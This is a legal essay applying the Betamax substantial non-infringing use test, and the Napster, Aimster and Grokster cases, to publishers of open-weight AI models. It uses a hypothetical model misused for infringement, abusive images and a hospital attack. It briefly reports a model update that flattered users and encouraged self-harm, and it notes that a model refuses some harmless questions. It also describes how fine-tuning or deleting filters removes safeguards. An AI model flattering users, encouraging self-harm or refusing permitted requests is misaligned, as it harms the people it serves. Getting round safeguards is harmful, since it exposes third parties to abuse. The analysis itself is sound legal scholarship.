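# Applying the Substantial Non-Infringing Use Test to Open-Weight AI Models

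## Open model weights and liability for other people's acts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it. Many people use such models lawfully, but others use them to infringe copyrights, make abusive images or prepare cyberattacks. US law sometimes holds one person liable for a wrong that another commits, and the difficulty is deciding when a model's publisher should be liable for what its users do.

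One possible rule comes from copyright law. In 1984, in a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder, the Supreme Court held that selling a copying device does not by itself make the seller liable for buyers' infringements if the device is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. OpenAI and Microsoft have raised this rule against the *New York Times*, as Ben Anderson recounts in a law-journal note on AI platforms and copyright. But those companies run their models on their own computers, which is different from publishing weights.

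### What publishing the weights changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access to AI models. The scale starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models that people use through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user supplies. Next are models whose weights anyone can download, and last are models released with their training data and code as well. People often call downloadable models "open source", but most developers keep the training data and code to themselves, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

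The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and every request goes through those computers. With an open-weight model, the user has a copy of the weights and runs it without the developer's involvement.

The clearest difference between hosted and open-weight models is that a developer can recall a hosted one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.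 Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time. No developer could carry out such an order for weights that other people had already downloaded.

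After release, some control over an open-weight model passes to hosting sites and data centres, while the developer keeps very little. Sites that host downloads, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, though not to determined ones. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Many of those actors will have to rent the machines. A report by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work.

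A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anthropic required that customer data from Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that its staff could study attempts to get around the safeguards. The publisher of weights receives no prompts and has no accounts to close, and Tse and colleagues add that it cannot trace a given instance of misuse to its source. This lack of access benefits hospitals and banks, which can run the model without sending confidential records to anyone.

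Finally, other people can alter the model. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Others are in the weights themselves, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. Anyone who removes the safeguards can publish the modified model, so later users don't need the skill to remove them themselves. Casper and colleagues observe that long chains of such modifications, often across several countries, make it harder to determine who should be held responsible for a harm.

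There are good reasons to accept these drawbacks. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, small firms can build on a system they could never afford to train, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Both the benefits and the dangers have grown as the models have improved. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Any American liability rule will therefore most directly affect only some of the developers whose models Americans download.

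### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own unlawful act. Someone who infringes a film's copyright by copying it onto discs and selling them is directly liable. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's unlawful act, so the seller of a copying machine cannot be secondarily liable for a customer's use of it unless that use was unlawful.

Contributory liability, one of the two main forms of secondary liability in copyright, applies to people who help or encourage infringement, such as a shop that sells disc copiers with a leaflet explaining how to duplicate rented films. For decades many courts also imposed it on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, and Anderson's note still gives that definition. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider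 whose subscribers shared music files. A provider is now liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can show that intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to reject the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

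Vicarious liability depends on control and profit. Suppose the owner of a dance hall hires a band that draws a paying crowd and plays songs without a licence. The owner can be liable even if he doesn't know which songs the band will play, because he could have stopped the performance and he profited from it. Anderson traces the doctrine to the older rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts.

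Publishers of open weights have no practical power to stop a user, so a claim of vicarious liability against them will usually be weak. Anderson expects developers of open models to be the most likely to make this argument. The loss of control that worries safety researchers can therefore help a developer defend a copyright suit. A hosted service is in a worse position. In April 2025, a federal judge let the *Times*'s contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft go forward, stressing the ongoing relationship between the supplier and the user at the time of the infringement. That ruling came before *Cox*, and its reasoning may not survive, but it illustrates Anderson's worry that a developer who stays involved to improve safeguards may take on more legal risk than one who has no further involvement after release.

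It also helps to specify who "the developer" is. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making and use of generative AI into a supply chain, from the creative works in the training data through training, fine-tuning and deployment to the output a user requests. The paper describes a model by itself as "an inert artifact", which someone must build into a working service before most people can use it. One company may do nearly all of this for a hosted chatbot, but with open weights, one firm may train the model, a hobbyist fine-tune it, a third party offer it in an app and a stranger type the prompt. Secondary liability has to be argued separately for each of them.

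### One model and three misuses

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, publishes the weights of Heron, a model that writes text and code and makes pictures. Larkfield has trained Heron to refuse requests for sexual images of real people and for help with hacking, and supplies a filter program with the model.

Anna asks Heron for a picture of a film studio's cartoon fox and prints it on T-shirts, which she sells. The studio can sue Anna for direct copyright infringement. To hold Larkfield liable as well, it must establish contributory or vicarious liability as the federal courts define them.

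Ben deletes the filter, fine-tunes Heron on photographs of a former classmate and posts sexual images of her online. The harm is to her privacy and dignity rather than to a work she owns, so copyright has little to do with it. She and the prosecutors will look instead to state laws on intimate images and to the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. If the classmate is a child, the much stricter laws on child sexual abuse material apply. Whether Larkfield is also liable depends on the wording of each statute, particularly whether it covers only those who make or spread the images or also those who supply the tool.

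Carl downloads a copy of Heron that someone else has modified to remove its refusals. He uses it to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network and locks the files. Computer-crime law, chiefly the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, governs Carl's conduct. To convict Larkfield as his accomplice, prosecutors would generally have to prove that it meant to help. The hospital might also sue Larkfield for its losses under state negligence or product liability law. The parties would then dispute whether Larkfield took reasonable care, whether it should have foreseen this misuse, and whether the acts of Carl and the unknown modifier came between its conduct and the damage.

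Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It has exceptions for intellectual property and federal criminal law, so it would not help Larkfield against the studio or federal prosecutors. Larkfield might try it against the classmate or the hospital, but whether that would work is unclear. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) reports that no party had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text as of April 2026. A defendant who did would have to argue that the user, not the model's developer, provided the content.

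### Three tests for the publisher's liability

Courts and legislators could decide whether Larkfield is liable by looking at what it made, how people use its model, or what it said and did to encourage that use.

A design test looks at the product itself, but the term can be read in two ways, with very different results. On one reading, the court asks whether the developer made the product for a wrongful purpose. The Betamax rule is a test of this kind, because a product with substantial lawful uses passes regardless of what most buyers do with it. So is the second route to liability in *Cox*, which covers services tailored to infringement. Heron passes easily, but a modified model that was built to undress women in photographs and does little else would fail.

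On the other reading, the court asks whether the developer could have used what product liability law calls a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. A general-purpose model can fail this test even if it has many good uses. The classmate has an argument if Larkfield could have left sexual images out of Heron's training data at acceptable cost, and if doing so would have prevented Ben from making his pictures. Anderson proposes replacing the Betamax rule in copyright with a similar inquiry that would also cover the developer's processes, such as testing a model by attacking it, filtering requests and outputs, and cutting off repeat infringers. Filtering and cutting off users suit hosted services far better than open weights, because Ben will delete any filter Larkfield ships and has no account to cut off. For open weights, the remaining measures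 are mostly work on the training data and the weights that a developer must do before release. Anderson concedes that courts would struggle to establish which designs were available and reasonable at a given date, because the technology changes quickly and companies keep their methods secret.

This second reading also changes the kind of liability at issue, because a developer who loses under it is liable for its own poor design, even though someone else did the final harm. Tran identifies this as the weak point in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress from March 2026. The framework would forbid states to penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. If a state fines Larkfield for leaving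 out a safeguard that would have stopped Ben, lawyers will disagree over whether the fine penalizes bad design or Ben's conduct. Tran argues that the two are hard to separate for a product whose outputs depend on both the design and the user.

Under a usage-mix test, a court asks what share of a product's actual use is lawful. The test's advantage is that it considers what people do with the product rather than what they could do with it. But the court must first choose what to count. If Heron drafts a million letters and helps with one attack on a hospital, the unlawful share of its outputs is tiny, but the harm may still be enormous. The court must also decide whether Carl's modified copy counts as Heron. And there is little evidence of actual use, because Larkfield cannot see the prompts.

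Liability under an inducement test depends on whether the supplier encouraged the wrongful use by words or acts. The Supreme Court adopted this test for copyright in *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, and required "purposeful, culpable expression and conduct". Larkfield would fail the test if it advertised Heron as the model that will draw any celebrity naked, but it would pass if it published the weights with a dry technical note, no matter how foreseeable the abuse was.

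The tests can disagree on the same facts. Suppose Larkfield announced Heron in neutral terms, skipped a cheap step in cleaning its training data, and later learned from a survey that a third of users were making abusive images. Larkfield would escape liability under the inducement test and the first reading of the design test, but could well lose under the second reading. Under a usage-mix test, the outcome would depend on where the court set the limit, which the test itself does not specify.

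The Betamax rule is part of copyright law, so it gives Larkfield an argument against the studio but, under existing law, none against the classmate, the hospital or a prosecutor. Applying it to their cases is a policy proposal, which a legislature, or a court developing the common law, would have to adopt on its merits. Only some of the original reasons for the rule apply to those cases. The Court took the rule from patent law, where the concern was that an owner who could stop the sale of a useful product would gain control over trade that the patent does not cover. A hospital suing over locked files has no monopoly to extend, but lawful users could still lose a useful product because of what others did with it.

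## The Betamax case and the test it created

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a lawsuit that Universal and Walt Disney Productions had brought in California eight years earlier. The suit concerned the Betamax, a home video recorder with a tuner that let owners record one channel while watching another and a timer that could start a recording when nobody was in. The studios argued that people who taped their films and programmes infringed copyright, and that Sony was liable because it made and sold the machine. They also sued Sony's American subsidiary, its advertising agency, four retailers and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths. Griffiths was a client of the studios' law firm, and they sought no relief from him.

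The studios wanted damages, Sony's profits, and an injunction that would either stop sales of the recorder or force Sony to alter it so that it could not copy copyrighted broadcasts. Berkeley law professor Samuelson (2025) notes in *Generative AI*, a lecture on copyright and new technologies, that five million American households owned video recorders by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. On the studios' theory, everyone who had taped a programme without permission was an infringer.

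### What people taped, and why it was lawful

In 1978, both sides surveyed several hundred Betamax owners about their habits. Most owners mainly did what the courts called time-shifting, which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine this way at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed. Many owners also kept tapes, and the average owner had between 25 and 32. Sports made up only 7.3% of the recording, and entertainment shows made up more than 80%.

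The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. An appeals court reversed him in 1981, reasoning that people bought the recorder mainly to copy television and that nearly all television was under copyright. The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments twice before ruling for Sony, five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority and Justice Harry Blackmun for the dissenters.

Stevens gave two reasons for finding time-shifting lawful. The first was that some copyright owners permitted it. Officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection to home taping, and so did Fred Rogers, who owned the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide that listed 107 programmes and allowed some home taping of 62 of them. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television,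 and Stevens would not let them block a machine that other owners were content for people to use. He wrote that a copyright owner who sues the seller of copying equipment must either seek relief that affects only its own works or speak for virtually all the owners concerned.

His other reason was that time-shifting was fair use even without permission. Fair use allows some unlicensed copying after a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Time-shifters copied whole programmes, which normally counts against fair use. But they did so privately and for no profit, and the broadcaster had already invited them to watch the whole programme free. The studios admitted they had suffered no harm so far and could not show that any was likely. The majority did not decide whether keeping a library of tapes was also fair use.

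Blackmun thought fair use was for people who make something new, such as critics and teachers, and that a viewer who tapes a film adds nothing to it. He also thought the studios had lost something of value, because people who would pay for a recorder would probably pay a royalty to watch at a convenient hour. But he conceded that if time-shifting was fair use, Sony would win under almost any definition of contributory infringement, since both sides agreed that time-shifting was the recorder's main use. The majority therefore did not need a lenient test to decide for Sony, and the leniency would matter only for later products whose main use was unlawful.

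### The rule borrowed from patent law

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so Stevens turned to the Patent Act, which does. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(c), a seller is liable for supplying a material part of a patented invention if the seller knows the part is especially made or adapted for infringing the patent. The section excludes any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". A staple article is an ordinary product with many uses.

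Dry ice is an example from an older patent case. Suppose an inventor patents a refrigerator cooled by dry ice. A firm that knowingly sells a bracket shaped to fit only that refrigerator may be liable when its customers build infringing copies, but a firm that sells dry ice is not liable, even if some of its customers build them too. If the inventor could stop the sale of dry ice, he would control its use in shipping fish and making stage fog, although he invented neither dry ice nor those uses.

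Applying this reasoning to the recorder, Stevens wrote that holding Sony liable would give the studios control over a product that copyright does not cover. The studios had suggested that Sony could pay them a continuing royalty instead of stopping sales. He replied in a footnote that this showed only that they were willing to license a monopoly in recorders, which they had no right to claim. Copyright owners deserved effective, not merely symbolic, protection, but other people were entitled to carry on "substantially unrelated areas of commerce". Selling copying equipment was therefore not contributory infringement if people widely used it for legitimate purposes, and Stevens added that the equipment "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

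That last sentence is the Betamax rule. Stevens also said the lawful uses must be "commercially significant", but he declined to say how much use that required, since time-shifting was enough however the phrase was defined. Sony was not liable merely because it had reason to know some customers would copy unlawfully. Its only contact with them was at the moment of sale, and the trial judge had found no evidence that its advertising influenced the copying at issue.

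The legal scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer criticise the Court's borrowing from patent law. In Anderson's summary, they argue that copyright's rules on secondary liability grew out of tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, and that Congress left those rules alone when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. They think the Court should have asked whether Sony could reasonably have designed the recorder differently, and that Sony would still have won. The Court has not adopted this view. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Sony's music company and again tied contributory liability to the Patent Act, treating a service as tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

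### Capability against proportion

Blackmun agreed that makers of typewriters, cameras and photocopiers needed protection, but he would have based that protection on how customers used the product. If a significant portion of the use was lawful, the maker would not be liable. If virtually all of it was infringing, the maker could be liable, and if nobody would buy the product for its lawful uses alone, the maker was knowingly profiting from infringement. The trial judge had declined to find what percentage of home taping was legal, so Blackmun would have sent the case back for that finding. He thought a test of mere capability would nearly eliminate liability for contributory infringement. He wrote that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to think of some substantial lawful use for a copying machine.

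The dissent had a point, because a lawyer can describe a lawful use for nearly anything. But a maker can apply the majority's test before the product goes on sale. Under a test based on actual use, a product might be lawful in its first year and unlawful in its third, though the maker had done nothing in between. Early use can also be a poor guide to how people will eventually use a new technology. Later judges who tried to put a figure on substantial use argued over whether 9% or 10% was enough.

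Blackmun's test is harder to apply in practice to open-weight models than to the Betamax. Sony and the studios could both survey Sony's customers. The publisher of a model's weights has no customer list, and people who use a model for something unlawful are unlikely to answer a survey about it. Whichever side had to prove the proportion of non-infringing use, the copyright owner or the developer, would usually lose for lack of evidence.

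Blackmun also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy. It had protected Sony largely for fear that lawful users would lose the recorder, but a judge could have found Sony liable without banning the recorder. The judge could have awarded damages or a royalty, or Sony might have built a recorder that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programmes. Congress later tried something similar with digital audio tape. Samuelson recounts that the Audio Home Recording Act allowed private copying and put a levy on the devices to compensate copyright owners, but it did not cover computer hard drives, and people soon copied their music onto those instead.

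These gentler remedies would be harder to use against the publisher of a free model. A royalty has to be based on a price, and many developers charge nothing for a download. A court could order a developer to add a safeguard to the next version, but that would not change the copies people already had. Blackmun was right that liability need not mean a ban, but a judge would have fewer alternatives to a ban in a case about open weights.

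### Applying the test to an open-weight model

Suppose the studio sues Larkfield, Heron's publisher, for contributory infringement over Anna's cartoon-fox T-shirts. A court applying the Betamax rule would have to decide three questions.

A court would need to find that Larkfield supplied an article to the public. A set of weights is a file rather than a physical device, but Anderson points out that the Supreme Court readily treated file-sharing software as a product in *Grokster*, and sees no reason why AI software should be different. It should not matter that Heron is free, since the *Grokster* companies also gave their software away. Larkfield, like Sony, has no further dealings with its users after it hands over the product.

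Heron can draw the fox because Larkfield trained it on pictures of the fox, which makes the comparison with a video recorder awkward. In 1911 the Court held a film company liable for selling an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* to dealers who arranged for its exhibition. Stevens distinguished that case because the film company had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a recorder and the programmes came from the studios' own broadcasts. If a court decided that Heron's weights contain a copy of the fox pictures, Larkfield would look more like the film company than like Sony. It would also face a claim of direct infringement, and the Betamax rule is not a defence to that claim.

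The studio would next have to prove that a user infringed. Anna's T-shirts make this fairly easy, because she copied a character to sell it. Many uses are less clear. Samuelson gives the example of someone who asks for a picture of Iron Man at the supermarket, and suggests that if such pictures are fair use, claims against the developers may fail as the claim against Sony did. The studio would also have to find actual examples. Universal and Disney proved 32 recordings of their works, with the help of Griffiths and four other witnesses. A studio suing Larkfield would have to find infringing pictures and show that they came from Heron rather than a rival, without any record of prompts to search.

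The last question is whether Heron is capable of substantial lawful use, and Larkfield should win easily on this point. Heron can draft letters, fix computer programs and illustrate a parish newsletter. Anderson has no figures on how people use generative models, but thinks the lawful share is very likely at least as large as the shares that satisfied judges in earlier cases, and probably far larger. The main counterargument is that everything a model produces is an unlawful adaptation of its training data, which would leave no lawful uses. Plaintiffs have argued this against Meta and against Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, and judges have been sceptical. Unless courts accept that argument, nearly every general-purpose model passes this part of the test.

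A modified model could fail the test. Hobbyists often publish their fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes that works only when loaded with the original model. Suppose someone trains an adapter on one studio's films, and all it does is make Heron draw the studio's characters accurately. The adapter resembles the bracket that fits only the patented refrigerator, and Anderson expects the makers of products that are "good for nothing else" but infringement to lose. The adapter's maker could still reply that fans use it for parody, or that the studio's own animators could use it with permission. A court would have to decide whether those uses were substantial or only hypothetical.

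If the same person publishes a complete set of altered weights, the court must also decide which uses to count, because the altered model can still draft letters. Blackmun addressed a similar problem in a footnote, where he left out playing bought tapes and making home movies on a Betamax because a recorder without a tuner could do both and the studios did not object to such recorders. By that reasoning, a court should look only at what the alteration adds to Heron. The majority did not adopt this approach, and without it a modifier could pass the test with a specialised copying tool by leaving the model's other abilities in place.

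Removing Heron's refusals, as whoever modified Carl's copy did, would probably not make the model fail the test under either approach. The modified model still does everything useful that Heron did, and it may answer some harmless questions that Heron refused out of caution.

A developer that passes the test can still be liable for encouraging infringement. Several Hollywood studios, including Disney, which lost to Sony in 1984, are now litigating this issue with Midjourney, which runs a hosted image generator. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Midjourney has relied on the *Cox* ruling to try to narrow the lawsuit, and the studios respond that *Cox* leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement.

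### Harm without a monopoly

Whether the Betamax rule should also protect Larkfield from claims by the hospital whose files Carl locked, or by Ben's former classmate, depends on how many of the reasons for the rule still hold in those cases.

The reason from patent law does not apply to negligence. If the hospital wins damages from Larkfield, it gains no power to license Heron or decide who may download it. Stevens's caution about enlarging copyright does not apply either. He stressed that copyright is wholly a creation of statute, so Congress should adapt it to new technology. Negligence is mostly judge-made law, and judges have been adapting it to new machines since the arrival of the railways.

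Another objection is that the test ignores the size of the harm. Sony won on evidence that time-shifting had cost the studios nothing. But any substantial lawful use satisfies the test, however bad the unlawful uses are, so it would treat a model that helps to shut down an emergency ward like a recorder that might cost a studio some income from reruns. It would protect both Larkfield and the person who stripped out Heron's refusals, and it would remove a legal reason for either of them to take a cheap precaution, even one that would have prevented the harm to the hospital.

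The best argument for extending the rule is that holding a developer liable could harm lawful users who are not parties to the case. The U.S. Supreme Court had the same concern about viewers who wanted to tape programmes and broadcasters who wanted to reach them. If the hospital sued Larkfield, an award of damages could deprive Heron's lawful users of the model, just as an injunction could. Sony could have added a royalty to the price of each recorder, but Larkfield gives Heron away, so it collects nothing from the many harmless users to pay for the few harmful ones. After one large judgment, its safest course might be to stop publishing weights. This argument is stronger for a university laboratory than for a large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services. It also depends on how often such suits would succeed, which nobody yet knows.

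A second argument for extension is that the common law already protects general suppliers in a similar way, even where no monopoly is involved. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reviewed the cases on aiding and abetting in a separate opinion in *Cox*, in which she agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's result but not its reasons. A man who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable for the shooting even if he would prefer that nobody got hurt, but general knowledge of wrongdoing is not enough. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The makers knew that some of these sales occurred, but they sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

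Larkfield is at least as remote from Carl. It knows that somebody will misuse Heron but not who, and an unknown modifier stands between it and Carl. Under these cases, a person who supplies something useful to the public does not join in every wrong that a customer commits with it. If the Betamax rule means only that, it can easily apply outside copyright. A court should not infer that Larkfield meant to help Carl merely because it published a model that can do harm as well as good. The Court described the rule this way in *Grokster*, as a limit on inferring a supplier's intent from the product.

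But in that form the rule would give Larkfield little it doesn't already have, because the hospital's most promising claims do not require intent. A negligence suit would be about Larkfield's own lack of care. To block that suit, the Betamax rule would have to give immunity for carelessness, and neither the Betamax case nor the aiding-and-abetting cases go that far. Gun makers have broad immunity, with exceptions, but it comes from a 2005 act of Congress, not the common law. Model developers who want the same immunity would have to justify it by the value of open models and the likelihood that damages would drive those models off the market.

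## Napster, Aimster and Grokster on usage share and encouragement

The Betamax majority did not say how much lawful use counts as substantial. It also did not need to decide what happens when a supplier encourages infringement, because Sony had not done so. File-sharing programs raised both issues. Record companies and film studios sued the suppliers of several such programs. Appeals courts ruled on Napster in 2001 and Aimster in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled on Grokster in 2005. Most of the files that people swapped were under copyright, but each supplier argued that its product could also be used lawfully. The suppliers lost all three cases, but no court set a minimum share of lawful use.

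### Napster's central index

Napster gave away a program called MusicShare. When a user logged on, the program sent the names of that user's music files to Napster's servers, which added them to an index of the files available from users then online. When another user searched for a song title, the servers sent that user's computer the location of a copy. The song then passed from one user's computer to the other's without going through Napster's servers.

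In July 2000 a federal trial judge ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the record companies' music until the case could be tried. Napster appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Open Casebook's *Anti-Piracy and Rights Enforcement* (2018) reprints the appeals court's opinion. The record companies' evidence suggested that as much as 87% of the files on Napster were under copyright, and the trial judge had refused to apply the Betamax rule partly because of figures like this. The appeals court thought she had given too much weight to how people were using Napster at the time and had ignored what the system could do. It also refused to infer that Napster knew about infringement merely because people can use file-sharing technology to infringe.

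Napster lost because it knew that specific infringing files were on its system and did not block the users who supplied them, though it could have. The court required copyright owners to identify their works and the infringing files before Napster had to act. It also found that the record companies were likely to succeed on vicarious liability, and held that the Betamax rule is no defence to such a claim. Napster had reserved the right to close any account, and its future revenue depended on attracting more users with more music. But the court limited Napster's duty to what its system allowed. Napster could search the file names in its index but could not examine the music itself.

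A company that hosts an image model resembles Napster, because it receives every request and can close accounts. Larkfield only publishes Heron's weights, so if the studio complains about Anna's cartoon fox, Larkfield can neither find her copy of Heron nor disable it. It would have a good defence to both of the claims that Napster lost. Since *Cox*, knowing about specific infringements is not enough to make even a hosted service liable for contributory infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

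The ruling against Napster gave programmers a reason to avoid central indexes. Seltzer recounts in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that they quickly wrote decentralised programs for the same users, and asks whether this was inducement or sensible risk management. Open-weight developers could also be accused of inducement, since their lack of control likewise reduces their liability.

### Aimster and the demand for evidence

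John Deep's Aimster worked through instant-messaging services such as AOL's. Users could swap files with chosen "buddies" or with everyone on the system. Aimster's server matched requests to files, much as Napster's did, but its software encrypted what users sent each other. A trial judge in Chicago shut the service down with a preliminary injunction, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the injunction.

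Judge Richard Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, rejected both sides' extreme positions. In his account, the record companies thought a single known infringing use was enough to make a supplier liable, and Aimster thought a single lawful use was enough to protect it. Posner reasoned that a shop selling slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution, even if it knows some of its customers are prostitutes. But the owner of a massage parlour is an accomplice if his staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages.

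Posner thought a court needed "some estimate of the respective magnitudes" of lawful and infringing use to tell one kind of business from the other. He suggested five ways people might use Aimster that were lawful, or at least arguably so, such as swapping songs by new bands that had waived their rights or downloading a CD they owned but had left at home. But he wanted to know how probable these uses were. The record companies had shown enough to require Deep to produce some evidence, and Deep lost because he offered none that anyone had ever used Aimster lawfully. Posner was willing to count future uses too. He observed that the Betamax ruling had come to look prescient, because people ended up using video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented.

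This is a usage-mix test, but a fairly easy one that Larkfield could probably pass. Deep did not produce even one witness to lawful use. Larkfield cannot prove what share of Heron's use is lawful, but it could call a small firm that has built a product on Heron, a researcher who has studied it and the editor of the parish newsletter.

Posner's second requirement would be harder to meet. If a file-sharing service has substantial infringing uses as well as lawful ones, the provider must show that it would have been "disproportionately costly" to eliminate the infringement or at least reduce it substantially. This is close to requiring a reasonable alternative design. The studio could argue that Larkfield should have removed pictures of the fox from Heron's training data, and Larkfield would have to prove that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. The requirement is hard to reconcile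 with the Betamax case. Posner himself noted that Sony could have left out the fast-forward button, which viewers used to skip commercials, and that the majority had not discussed such changes. The Supreme Court did not adopt his requirement in *Grokster*.

### Encryption and wilful blindness

Deep argued that he could not have known what people were copying because Aimster's encryption hid it from him. Posner replied that wilful blindness is knowledge, so someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid learning the details is as much at fault as someone who knows them. He cited a drug trafficker who sometimes pretended to be busy under the hood of his car during a delivery. *Aimster Loses*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the ruling, notes how strongly the court emphasized the encryption and asks why Aimster chose it.

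A studio could make a similar argument about open weights. Larkfield could have hosted Heron and seen every prompt, but it chose a form of release that hides all use from it, although it knew that some people would misuse the model.

Larkfield has a good reply. Posner said only that a service provider who would otherwise be liable cannot escape liability by refusing to look. He accepted that privacy has social value, and did not hold that anyone who supplies encryption is liable for what it conceals. Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge, but the copyright owner must still prove the rest of its case. The rest of the case against Deep was strong, because his server arranged every swap and he sold membership, for $4.95 a month, of a club whose members could download the 40 most popular songs with one click. Larkfield, by contrast, does nothing for Anna after she downloads Heron.

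Deep also failed to show that hiding the traffic from Aimster itself made the service more valuable or cheaper to run. Larkfield could show that a hospital uses Heron because patients' records never leave the building, and that researchers need the weights to study how the model works. Both benefits depend on users having their own copy of the weights, which also prevents Larkfield from watching what they do with the model. Sony could not see what people taped at home either, and the Supreme Court did not treat that as wilful blindness.

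The reply is weaker if Larkfield avoided learning what it could easily have found out before release. Suppose its engineers proposed spending a morning testing whether Heron would draw famous characters, and a manager refused because he did not want the answer in writing. Or suppose Heron's licence forbade outside researchers to publish what they found. Neither decision has anything to do with the benefits of open weights. Anderson suggests that courts might treat a developer's reluctance to allow outside research as an unreasonable choice. In copyright, wilful blindness matters less now that knowledge alone is not enough for liability, but it could still matter under other laws that punish people who knowingly help a wrongdoer.

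### Grokster and the evidence of intent

The companies Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users' computers search one another without a central server. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on the network that Grokster used were copyrighted works. The companies disputed his methods but conceded that most downloads were infringing. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs and were sharing billions of files a month. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for the companies in 2004, reasoning that the programs were capable of substantial lawful use and that the companies did not know about specific infringements when they could do something about them.

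The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in June 2005, in an opinion by Justice David Souter. The studios had asked the Court to deny Betamax protection to any product that people use "principally" for infringement. Souter declined to revisit the Betamax rule or quantify how much lawful use it requires. He held that the rule only prevents courts from inferring a supplier's intent from the product and its uses. If other evidence shows that the supplier distributed the product to promote infringement, the supplier is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product has lawful uses.

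Souter emphasised three kinds of evidence, much of which concerned the companies' pursuit of Napster's users, who were about to lose their source of free music. StreamCast distributed a Napster-compatible program and advertised it to those users. In one draft advertisement, it warned that Napster would soon charge a fee or be shut down, and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Grokster apparently derived its name from Napster's, and it put codes in its website so that people who searched for Napster would find Grokster instead. StreamCast's executives also counted the songs by certain commercial artists on their network, and its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because this would bring publicity.

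The companies had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had refused another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of those it suspected of monitoring its network. Souter thought the lack of filtering reinforced the other evidence of intent. But in footnote 12 he explained that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a supplier liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if the product was capable of substantial lawful use.

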